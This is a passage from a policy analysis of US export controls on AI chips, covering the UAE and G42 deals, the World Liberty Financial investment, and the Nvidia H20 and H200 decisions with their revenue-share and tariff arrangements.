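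Supporters of the deals also expect the chips to tie the Gulf to American technology. A country that builds its data centers around Nvidia's hardware and software would find it expensive to switch to Huawei, and American cloud companies could use the same sites to serve Asia and Africa. Supporters argue that refusing to sell would push the UAE toward China.

G42's history gives this argument some support, since the company did turn from Huawei toward American suppliers. But it did so while it needed US approval for every large chip purchase, so its history supports selling under conditions much more than it supports the license-free access G42 got later.

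Gulf investors have also backed French technology. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, expanded its stake in a Paris data center built around the French developer Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in a French quantum computing firm. Both investments suggest that the Emirati and Saudi governments want to keep options besides American AI.

### Diversion, offshoring and authoritarian control

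Someone could smuggle GB300s from Abu Dhabi to China, but moving 35,000 of them unnoticed would be difficult. A Chinese developer could more easily rent computing power in the UAE, possibly through a shell company, and train a model there over the internet. Inspectors counting the chips would not detect this, because none would be missing. Limits on customers therefore matter more than chip counts, and those limits were in the unpublished licenses.

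The UAE's record is a reason to take this worry seriously. In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren called the country a leading hub for illegal shipments of controlled technology to the Middle East and China. The letter also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US spies had intercepted Chinese communications about using G42 to steal American technology and algorithms. G42 could be a target of such a plan rather than a willing partner.

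Offshoring could cause problems even if no chip or model ever reached China. The more American AI runs in Abu Dhabi, the more influence the Emirati government has over it, including in disputes unrelated to technology. The data centers are also within range of Iranian missiles. Iran struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE early in the 2026 war, and by that summer Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline for months. American data centers gave Iran more American targets, although the deals' supporters had hoped the centers would commit Washington more firmly to defending the Gulf.

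The danger of authoritarian control gets less attention in Washington. Tahnoon oversees both the UAE's security services and its largest AI company, G42. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously ran a social media app that US intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati surveillance tool, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff. The safeguards that officials have described publicly deal with diversion to China, not with how the UAE treats its own residents, so the UAE might not break any of them by using the chips to monitor its critics.

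### License-free access in July 2026

By July 2026, only a first batch of chips had reached G42. On July 10, BIS removed the license requirement for the UAE's government, including its armed forces, for G42 and its cloud computing subsidiary Core42, and for eight American companies operating in the country, including Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and xAI. It also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mainly of close allies.

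BIS justified the chip access on military grounds. The UAE had supported the United States in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, and was an official Major Defense Partner. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the access as a reward. Rewarding an ally in wartime is a foreign policy purpose, which the Export Control Reform Act allows, but it does not show that the chips had become any safer in Emirati hands.

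Investment came up again in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Directly after announcing license-free chips, it reports that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Here the government itself connected chip access with money, so the evidence for the connection doesn't depend on leaks.

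The rule leaves the US government some control over G42. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it if they are not American companies by then. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would bring the company more firmly under US law, though the data centers would stay in Abu Dhabi and it is unclear how much influence Tahnoon would keep.

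When other companies apply for the same access, the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally review license applications, have no stated role. BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, without explaining why it singled out that company.

Career staff at the Commerce Department had warned against the change, according to three former officials and two other people cited in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. With five sources, this is probably true. Warren pointed out that the UAE belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls, and asked whether other departments had objected. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate"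 and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

The change also ended the license conditions, since buyers no longer needed a license. Just Security concluded that this removed the limits on Chinese remote access and that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return. BIS's general restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. The November 2026 rule on remote access also addresses the risk of Chinese customers, but it came four months after the change.

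### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Tahnoon's connection to the Trump family became public on January 31, 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that an investment company he backed had bought nearly half of World Liberty Financial. Trump and his sons had launched the cryptocurrency company in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and Witkoff's sons.

The basic facts of the purchase are fairly well established, since the Journal reviewed company documents and a World Liberty spokesman, David Wachsman, acknowledged the deal to ABC News. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the buyer, Aryam Investment 1, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty. Invezz (2026) reported that $187 million of the first $250 million installment went to Trump family entities. At least $31 million reportedly went to the Witkoff family. Peng Xiao of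 G42 and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board.

A second transaction followed in May 2025, when MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid with World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin holds the buyer's dollars and keeps the interest. At 4% a year, $2 billion earns $80 million, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate. The income would last only as long as someone held the tokens.

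The minority staff report, which Senate Banking Democrats released in June 2026, lists these payments alongside ten government decisions that helped the UAE. The decisions include the rescission of the Diffusion Rule, the May chip plan, the November license, an arms sale and a pardon for Binance's founder. The staff concluded only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The report relies mostly on news articles, and it cites no message, witness or document showing that anyone offered the investment in return for chips.

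Some items on the list are weak evidence. The rescission removed caps for more than 120 countries, so an Emirati payment is hardly needed to explain it. Humain received the same November approval as G42, and nobody has reported a Saudi stake in World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect because the Trump family has real estate business in Saudi Arabia, but it suggests that the administration might well have approved G42's chips without the Emirati investment.

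The July 2026 decision is harder to assess. This time the UAE got special treatment and Saudi Arabia did not, and officials reportedly overruled their own staff. The war and the family's business interests are both possible explanations, and there isn't enough public evidence to distinguish between them.

The White House denies any connection. Its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and there were "no conflicts of interest". Trump told reporters, "I don't know about it," and said his sons were handling the business. Wachsman called any link between the deal and the chip decisions "100% false". A person familiar with Tahnoon's investment said that nobody had discussed it with Trump and that G42 had not supplied the money. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that the company and the White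 House still denied any conflict in late November.

If Trump knew nothing of the investment, he can't have knowingly traded chips for it. But the trust doesn't remove the conflict, because his family benefits whoever manages the assets. The White House counsel, David Warrington, said in February 2026 that Witkoff had divested from World Liberty. However, Bloomberg Government's *Steve Witkoff Has Yet to Divest Trump-Linked Crypto Assets* (2025) reported that, according to the White House, he had not yet done so in September 2025. He therefore still had a financial interest in the company when the two countries agreed on the chip plan. A person close to Witkoff told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he took no part in the G42 negotiations but was briefed on them.

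In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified that he had not discussed Emirati export controls with World Liberty or the president's family. He did not answer when a House member asked whether Lutnick had. Lutnick's answer could matter a great deal because the Commerce Department controlled both the November license and the July rule.

### The buildout in late 2026

License-free access hasn't solved the Gulf's other problems. Just Security estimated that a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if construction were delayed six months, building costs excluding computing equipment were 10% higher, and war insurance cost 0.5% of the investment each year. Even so, satellite images showed progress at the Abu Dhabi campus that summer.

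Saudi Arabia's Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts in October 2026, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At two kilowatts per chip, the expansion is enough for about 42,000 chips, or 7% of the 600,000 Humain had planned. More than half of the new capacity would serve an American company, which fits both the hope of expanding American computing abroad and the complaint about moving it offshore.

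Saudi Arabia still lacks the UAE's favored status and will probably ask for it. In November, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) identified turmoil at Nvidia as another risk to both countries, because their plans depend so heavily on one supplier.

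## The H20: ban, reversal and the 15 percent revenue share

The Gulf states promised investments when they wanted American chips, but when Nvidia wanted to sell its H20 in China, President Trump asked the company to pay the US government directly. His administration had restricted the chip in April 2025 on security grounds. In July, during trade talks with China, the administration promised to let sales resume. In August it began issuing licenses as part of a deal in which Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of the revenue. The H20 didn't change in those four months, so the reversal is one of the better cases for examining motives other than security.

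### The April license requirement

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China and other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies based there. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government had cited the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2023 thresholds had not covered memory bandwidth or link speed, which were the H20's strengths. The new requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20 on either measure or on a combination of the two.

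This design fits the stated risk fairly well, because a supercomputer needs thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, and the H20's links were as fast as the H100's. In the Reuters report *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, published by Fidelity, a policy group claimed that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of existing limits on chips for supercomputers. The group thought DeepSeek's supercomputer probably broke the same limits. These were the group's judgments, not BIS findings, but they gave officials a reason to doubt that the older limits were enough.

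Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the actual charge was $4.5 billion, about as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold that quarter. AMD, whose MI308 chip now also needed a license, recorded about $440 million in net charges for the year.

Officials imposed these losses on a company whose chief executive was courting the president, which is fairly good evidence that they had a security motive in April. The trade war makes the motive harder to judge, because China introduced export controls on certain rare earths the same month. But US officials had been preparing the H20 control for months, so they probably didn't invent it as a bargaining chip, even if they soon used it as one.

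### From assurances to licenses

In July, Nvidia announced that it was taking steps to resume H20 sales in China because the government had assured it of licenses, The Hill reported. Jensen Huang met Trump on August 6. The Commerce Department began issuing licenses two days later, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). A person familiar with the matter told Lowenkron and Sasso that Nvidia would pay 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD the same share for the MI308, as part of a deal to secure the licenses.

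Trump confirmed the arrangement at a press conference on August 11. He said he had told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", because he was giving Nvidia "a release" (Associated Press, *‘We negotiated a little deal’*, 2025). Trump asked for 20% and Huang talked him down to 15%, according to Ruwitch's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025).

Huang later gave Congress a different opening figure. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reported that, in transcripts House committees released in December 2026, he said the administration had once proposed 50% and he had suggested 15%. The two men may have been describing different rounds of talks. In both accounts they haggled over a price, and neither account connects the 15% to what China could do with the chip.

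The two days between the meeting and the licenses are weak evidence that one led to the other, because officials might have issued the licenses that week anyway. The first licenses came about three and a half weeks after Nvidia's announcement, less than the 38 days BIS took on average in fiscal 2023. Trump's own explanation that he wanted something in return is better evidence. Presidents rarely describe a motive so plainly, though Trump also likes to present himself as a dealmaker and may have exaggerated how much depended on the payment.

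### Was the H20 obsolete?

Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had the same thing under a different name. His AI adviser, David Sacks, had called it a "heavily deprecated chip" in July, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). If they were right, the sales carried little risk and the government did little harm by taking a share of the revenue.

Twenty former officials and policy analysts disagreed in a July 28 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). The signers included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argued that the latest gains in AI came from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Such models need a lot of computing power after training, and the H20 supplied it better than the H100.

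The arithmetic supports them on this point. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier comparison would take about 175 seconds to write 10,000 tokens for a single user while working on a hard problem on the H20, and about 210 seconds on the H100, which the administration was still restricting as too capable.

The signers' argument about military use was weaker. They "fully expect[ed]" China's army to use H20s, citing military-civil fusion and a State Department claim that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. This evidence makes military use likely, but it doesn't show how much difference the H20 would make. They also argued that each H20 used scarce components that could have gone into chips for American developers, which is as much a commercial argument as a security one.

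Members of both parties objected. Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms were mass-producing (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). Five senior Democratic senators, including the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, expressed "grave concern" in a letter (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025).

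Trump's description of the H20 as obsolete had some merit for training AI models, but not for running them. It is also hard to reconcile with his own administration's concern in April that the chip could be used in a supercomputer. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s by then, which would be unlikely if they considered the chip obsolete.

### Chips in the trade talks

No official has pointed to a new assessment of the H20 between April and July, but the state of the trade talks had changed. Lutnick described the renewed sales as part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earths, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the H20 had been a negotiating chip in talks with China. These statements are much better evidence that the reversal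 was tied to the trade talks than the timing alone, because both men were senior members of the administration that made the bargain.

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets and other products, and China dominates their supply. Its April 2025 export restrictions threatened American carmakers and weapons makers. Before it reversed the H20 ban, BIS had lifted its controls on chip-design software in return for renewed licenses for magnets. The bureau also reportedly held back other actions against China during the talks.

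The pattern continued with a broader control. In late September, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. The security purpose was clear, since a listed company could otherwise try to order through a subsidiary. In October, China greatly widened its rare earth controls. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, Washington suspended the subsidiary rule for a year, and China waived some of its own controls.

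Both sides were due to end these concessions in November 2026. On November 9, China extended its waivers by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its suspension to January 10, 2027, effective the same day. The background section of the BIS rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), recounts the earlier dates and gives no security reason. The matching dates leave little doubt that the two governments were exchanging one set of controls for the other.

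### Is trading a control for minerals a security decision?

The reversal can be explained on national-security grounds. Fighter jets and missiles contain rare earth magnets, so an official who cared only about military strength might decide that a few months without them would hurt the United States more than some H20s would help China. Such an official would look for the control that would do the least harm if relaxed, and the H20 was among the weakest of the restricted data-center chips. The license requirement also stayed in place. Before April, Nvidia could sell the H20 to almost any Chinese company without a license. After the reversal, the government approved particular products for particular customers, and it could stop if China broke its side of the bargain.

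Even as a trade, the exchange still had a weakness, because the United States can't take back a chip once it is in a Chinese data center, where it may work for years, while China can cut off rare earths again whenever it likes. The July letter to Lutnick warned that loosening the restriction might "embolden China to seek additional access concessions". In October, China restricted more minerals and Washington gave up another control. Those events fit the warning but don't quite prove it, because BIS had issued the subsidiary rule first and Beijing may simply have been retaliating.

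The bargain with China also does not explain the 15% revenue share. If Washington allowed H20 sales in exchange for renewed mineral supplies, it had already agreed to that exchange when it promised the licenses in July. In August it asked Nvidia to pay for the same concession. The payment did not increase the supply of magnets or help keep the chips out of a supercomputer.

Bessent defended the arrangement by arguing that these chips raised no national security concern, according to Fortune (2025). If he was right, the security reason for requiring a license had disappeared, and the government was charging a company to lift a restriction it no longer needed. The payment also did nothing to reduce any danger the H20 did pose. The best reply is probably that the risk was small but real, and that the public deserved something for bearing it. But the administration hadn't decided what to do with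 the money, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15%*, so it had no plan to spend it on reducing that risk.

### Was the payment legal?

Under the Export Control Reform Act, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Dong (2026), a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the 15% share was such a fee because it applied to exactly the sales that the licenses allowed. A defender could answer that this provision covers only the handling of paperwork, which cost Nvidia nothing, and not a share of later sales. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the provision. Dong's reading seems more natural, though, because Trump described the payment as his condition for granting the release.

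The Constitution's Export Clause is another obstacle, because it forbids taxing goods "exported from any State". The Supreme Court reads that ban broadly. IBM used the clause to defeat a tax on insurance for exported goods, and the United States Shoe Corporation used it to escape a charge on exports passing through American ports. The main exception is a user fee, which pays for a government service and roughly matches how much of it the exporter uses.

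A share of revenue grows with the size of the sale, regardless of how much work BIS does on the license application. HotHardware's estimate of 1.5 million H20s for $23 billion implies a price of about $15,300 each, so at 15% Nvidia would owe about $2,300 per chip. That comes to $2.3 million on an order of 1,000 chips and $230 million on an order of 100,000, although BIS would hardly do a hundred times as much work on the larger application. A Case Western scholar told Fortune (2025) that the payment was clearly not a user fee.

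The government's better defense is that the H20 arguably isn't exported "from any State", because it is made in Taiwan and Nvidia can ship it to China without bringing it into the United States. Some court decisions support this narrower reading of the phrase, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. But winning that argument wouldn't be enough if the payment was another kind of tax, because Congress would still have had to authorize it and hadn't.

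Defenders can also say that the payments were voluntary, unlike a tax, because Nvidia and AMD agreed to the deal and either could have chosen not to sell in China. Reason (2025) said that the arrangement might "technically pass legal scrutiny" even though it looked like an export tax, and quoted a former export control official who said it resembled "bribery or blackmail, or both".

The companies had good commercial reasons to agree, because without the deal they would earn nothing from the chips. Nvidia's gross margin was 71% that year, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis* in its annual report. If the H20 earned the same margin, each $100 of sales would leave $71 after production costs and $56 after the government's share. For chips that Nvidia had already built and written off, it would keep $85 of each $100.

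That calculation also shows that "voluntary" means little here. The government had made the chips nearly worthless by blocking their main market, then offered relief for a price. The companies talked about the payment much as they would about a tax, not a gift. AMD warned investors that any request for a percentage of its revenue could bring litigation and raise its costs. Huang told Congress that the demand was unusual, but that Nvidia would comply if the government enacted the rule through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry.

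### Who could sue

The revenue-share deal was probably unconstitutional, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but might not face a court challenge soon. A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the payment caused and that a court could repair. If nobody with standing wants to sue, an illegal payment can continue for a long time. The table draws mainly on Dong's list of candidate plaintiffs.

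| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or AMD | The payment itself | If they won, the government could refuse the licenses |
| Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei | New competition at home | Beijing can protect them more easily than an American court can |
| American AI developers | Stronger Chinese rivals | They must show that the licenses depended on the payment |
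| Cloud companies with Chinese customers | Lost business when those customers buy their own chips | The same |
| American chip buyers | Delays or higher prices | They must show that chips for China displaced their orders |
| States that tax Nvidia or AMD | Less taxable income | The loss is tiny unless sales are large |

Trump's remarks would help several of these plaintiffs. If the administration wouldn't have issued the licenses without the money, any harm from the licenses is traceable to the illegal demand. The 2018 Act blocks most court review of BIS's decisions, but Dong argues that judges can still intervene when an agency violates a clear and mandatory prohibition, such as the ban on fees.

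The Congressional Research Service mentions only one lawsuit, which two Nvidia shareholders filed in January 2026, after Trump had announced a 25% share for the H200. They relied on the ban on fees but asked a Delaware court only for access to company records, so winning would not end the arrangement.

### What 15 percent would bring in

In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if geopolitical issues were resolved, according to investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now*. At the lower figure, the government would receive:

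$2 billion × 0.15 = $300 million

The table compares this with other sales figures.

| Sales | Revenue | 15% share |
|---|---|---|
| H20, low end of Nvidia's figure for one quarter | $2 billion | $300 million |
| H20, high end | $5 billion | $750 million |
| HotHardware's estimate for 1.5 million H20s | $23 billion | $3.45 billion |
| H20, actual sales under the August 2025 licenses | about $60 million | about $9 million |
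| MI308, actual sales to China in the last quarter of 2025 | about $390 million | about $59 million |

The New York Times estimated that the revenue share could raise up to $2 billion a year, according to RCR Wireless' *US government to take 15% cut of AI chip sales to China*. Even $3.45 billion would be less than 0.1 percent of annual federal revenue. Raising revenue is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason for reopening the Chinese market. The trade talks and Nvidia's lobbying are likelier reasons, and Trump may have valued the payment more as a visible victory than as income.

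### The incentive to approve

Even a small payment can distort licensing decisions, because the government receives money for approving sales but not for preventing risks. Suppose a Chinese company applies through Nvidia for 10,000 H20s, worth about $153 million at HotHardware's implied price. The Treasury gets $23 million if officials approve the whole order, half that if they cut the order in half because they distrust one of the buyer's subsidiaries, and nothing if they refuse.

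Revenue sharing would give the government more financial reason to approve exports as chips became more powerful. At the same press conference, Trump suggested that he might allow a weakened Blackwell chip into China for a cut of 30% to 50%. Even at the H20's price, 10,000 of those chips would bring in $46 million to $77 million. The higher charge would discourage some purchases, so it isn't entirely at odds with a security aim, but a policy based on risk would become stricter for more powerful chips.

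If the government can charge for lifting a control, it also has a reason to impose controls on products that aren't dangerous. Bessent called the chip deal "the model and the beta test" and said he could see it in other industries over time. A manufacturer of harmless equipment might then need an export license and have to pay for it.

Some features of the licensing system limit these incentives. BIS doesn't keep the money, and the reviewing officials at Defense, Energy and State gain nothing from an approval. The pressure falls mainly on political appointees, who can override those officials. The Progressive Policy Institute, which took no position on whether the H20 was safe to sell, argued that officials should decide by "impartial analysis and objective national security criteria". Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, was harsher, saying in DW that, if the reports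 were accurate, the administration seemed to be "trading away national security protections for revenue for the Treasury".

### A rule that never appeared

The government never turned the 15% share into a regulation. "To date the USG has not published a regulation codifying such requirement," Kress said on August 27, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In November, Nvidia reported in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) that officials expected "15% or more" but still had not published a rule. In August 2026, a year after the deal, AMD similarly described the 15% in a filing only as an expectation that officials had expressed.

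There is no clear public record that Nvidia or AMD has paid. Based on their reported sales, Nvidia would owe about $9 million and AMD about $59 million for the last quarter of 2025. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was prepared to pay, according to Jon Peddie Research. But AMD still called the payment an expectation the following August, so it probably had not been making regular transfers to the Treasury.

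Because the revenue-share arrangement existed only in conversations and press conferences, not in a regulation, the President didn't have to give Congress the explanation that a change in the export rules requires. It also left the companies unsure what they owed and potential plaintiffs without a published rule to challenge.

### How Beijing limited the sales

The payments were small mainly because Chinese companies bought very few H20s. In July, before the US issued the first licenses, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to ask whether the chip had "backdoors" that would let outsiders control it or extract data. Nvidia said it had none. In August, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work.

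Nvidia had earned about $50 million under the new licenses by late October, and about $60 million by its annual report. It had sold H20s worth roughly 77 times that total in the quarter when the April requirement took effect. At the price implied by HotHardware, $60 million would buy about 3,900 chips.

Beijing's discouragement was probably the main cause of weak H20 sales. Nvidia and AMD also depended on how many licenses Washington granted, and Chinese chips had improved. AMD sold more than six times as much in one quarter as Nvidia did under all of its H20 licenses, so Beijing evidently wasn't keeping out every American chip. The Chinese government's stated worry about backdoors is as hard to test as Washington's worry about supercomputers. Both governments had a security reason for restricting the H20, and China's restrictions also helped its own chipmakers.

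China's reluctance is weak evidence that the H20 was obsolete, since companies had been ordering the chip in huge quantities until the two governments intervened. But it does cast doubt on how much Beijing valued the concession. Washington may have obtained rare earths in return for a few thousand chips, which would be a good bargain on security grounds. However, US officials couldn't have counted in July on so few chips reaching China, and Nvidia was still talking about billions of dollars in sales at the end of August. The limit on how many H20s reached China came mostly from Beijing, not from conditions in the US licenses.

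## The H200 decision and what the license records show

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 to "approved customers in China" if the United States got 25% of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The offer also covered AMD's MI325X, as JD Supra noted. The charge was higher than the one he had set in August for the H20, a much weaker chip than the H200. This time BIS wrote a regulation, and in November 2026 a House committee published records of the licenses that followed. Outsiders can therefore compare the regulation's conditions with what officials approved, which the secrecy of licensing usually prevents.

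### From the H20 to the H200

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. The table compares it with the H20, AMD's chip and the limits BIS set in January 2026.

| | H20 | H200 | MI325X | Ceiling in the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 20,919 | below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 6,000 | below 6,500 |

The H200 is only about 20% faster than the H20 when one person uses a model, because both Nvidia chips then spend most of their time reading memory. The gap grows with the amount of arithmetic. When 200 people use the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples at once, the H20 takes about 95 milliseconds to produce one token for each of them, and the H200 takes about 15. In training, the H200 is up to 6.7 times as fast.

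The Biden administration had let Nvidia sell the H20 while withholding chips that were good at training. Trump's decision ended that distinction, since the H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, which had needed a license since 2022. The US kept a lead of about one generation. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's TPP. Keeping only that lead comes close to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

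Trump promised conditions that would protect national security, but the benefits he listed were economic. He said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" while the conditions protected security.

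The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) states that its main direct benefit is "to improve national security". That statement exempted the rule from an executive order that tells agencies to find ten old regulations to eliminate for each new one. BIS therefore had a practical reason to include the phrase, which makes it weak evidence of motive.

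### What the January 2026 rule changed

Since January 15, 2026, BIS has used case-by-case review for applications to sell chips below both ceilings to buyers in China or Macau, if the seller meets a list of conditions. Sellers still need a license, and officials can refuse it. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't face a presumption of denial.

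The ceilings seem to be based on the specifications of two products more than on a level of danger. AMD's MI325X qualified for easier review in 2026 because its TPP is 0.4% below the limit. The A100 had just reached the threshold BIS set in 2022, so it needed a license. BIS doesn't explain in the rule why a chip with a TPP of 20,900 is safe enough to consider and one with 21,000 is not.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China. Alibaba could therefore get H200s more easily for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur, even though it would control the chips in both places and China's army could reach them more easily in Shanghai. This difference is hard to explain as a response to the risk of military use.

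The table lists the main conditions for the easier review.

| Subject | What the seller must certify or provide | Does it address military use? |
|---|---|---|
| American supply | The sale won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users | No |
| Volume | Exports of the model to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of its sales to American users, measured in total TPP | Only by limiting China's total |
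| Buyer and purpose | No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no party on the Entity List | Yes |
| Remote users | The buyer's screening procedures, and a list of cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places | Yes |
| Trained models | Cloud providers and their customers won't pass model weights to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | Yes |
| Physical security | A description of the buyer's precautions | Slightly |
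| Testing | An independent American laboratory will check each shipment before export | Only by confirming the chip's performance |

### Conditions that protect American buyers

The supply condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, which the White House had helped keep out of the defense bill six weeks earlier. Unlike the act, the rule doesn't require Nvidia to offer the chips publicly or to let American buyers go first. Under the rule, sellers must also take "normal lead times" into account when they judge whether an American order is late, which leaves room for the argument about standard delivery times that critics had raised against the act's backlog test.

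The certification would be much easier for Nvidia to give for H200s already in a warehouse than for new ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so making more H200s for China could take capacity from American customers. While chips are scarce, that loss of capacity would matter to the overall competition in computing power. But a seller could fully meet the certification requirement and still supply a buyer that works for China's army.

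The volume limit is based on cumulative American deliveries of a model, from the day customers first received it until the day of the license application. If Nvidia had delivered one million H200s to American users by then, it could export 500,000 to China and Macau. A model with years of American sales therefore gets a large allowance. Each model has its own allowance, so AMD's exports don't count against Nvidia's.

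A chip that Nvidia sells only in China would get no allowance, because the limit is half of its US sales volume. The rule therefore discourages designing chips for the Chinese market, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. BIS explained the limit as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. It fits that aim loosely, since it doesn't count the chips that China makes or already has.

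### Conditions that address military use

The restrictions on buyers and remote users most directly target the risks that BIS cited in 2022. The list of cloud customers is especially useful because a military laboratory could rent an H200 in a commercial data center without anyone moving the chip. Few earlier controls addressed this kind of remote use inside China.

But the seller has to get this information from the Chinese buyer, which has a strong incentive to give reassuring answers. In 2022 BIS applied its license requirement to all of China, partly because military-civil fusion made civilian and military customers hard to tell apart. BIS doesn't explain in the 2026 rule what has since made them easier to tell apart. Under the rule, BIS will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but visits to the data centers aren't required.

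The testing requirement is much stricter. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, own no stake in any party to the sale, and measure the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and link speed. It may test a sample from each batch, as long as it chooses the sample itself. Testing would catch a seller that shipped a stronger chip than its license allowed. The main danger, though, is what a Chinese company does with an H200 that performs as advertised, and the rule relies mostly on promises to address that.

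### How the government collects the 25 percent

The government collects the 25% through an import tariff, which Trump imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a law that lets presidents restrict imports on national security grounds. BIS's rule does not mention the 25%. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule.

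A sale worth $100 million would work roughly like this:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes the H200s.
2. Nvidia brings them into the United States and pays a 25% tariff, or $25 million if customs values the chips at their sale price.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to China under its license.

Nvidia can't realistically skip the second step by shipping from Taiwan. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, while exports from abroad still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Even when the buyer and purpose are the same, a chip has a much better chance of approval if it passes through the United States and incurs the tariff.

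This is some of the best evidence in the rule that money shaped its design, because an American laboratory's staff could have done the independent testing in Taiwan. A reasonable reply is that customs officers can stop a suspicious shipment more easily at an American port. But that would help with mislabeled chips and unlicensed buyers, and much less with a licensed buyer that later misuses the chips.

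Unlike the 15% share of H20 sales, the tariff payment was set out in a published legal document. Its legality is still open to dispute because of the ban on export license fees.

### What the House committee released

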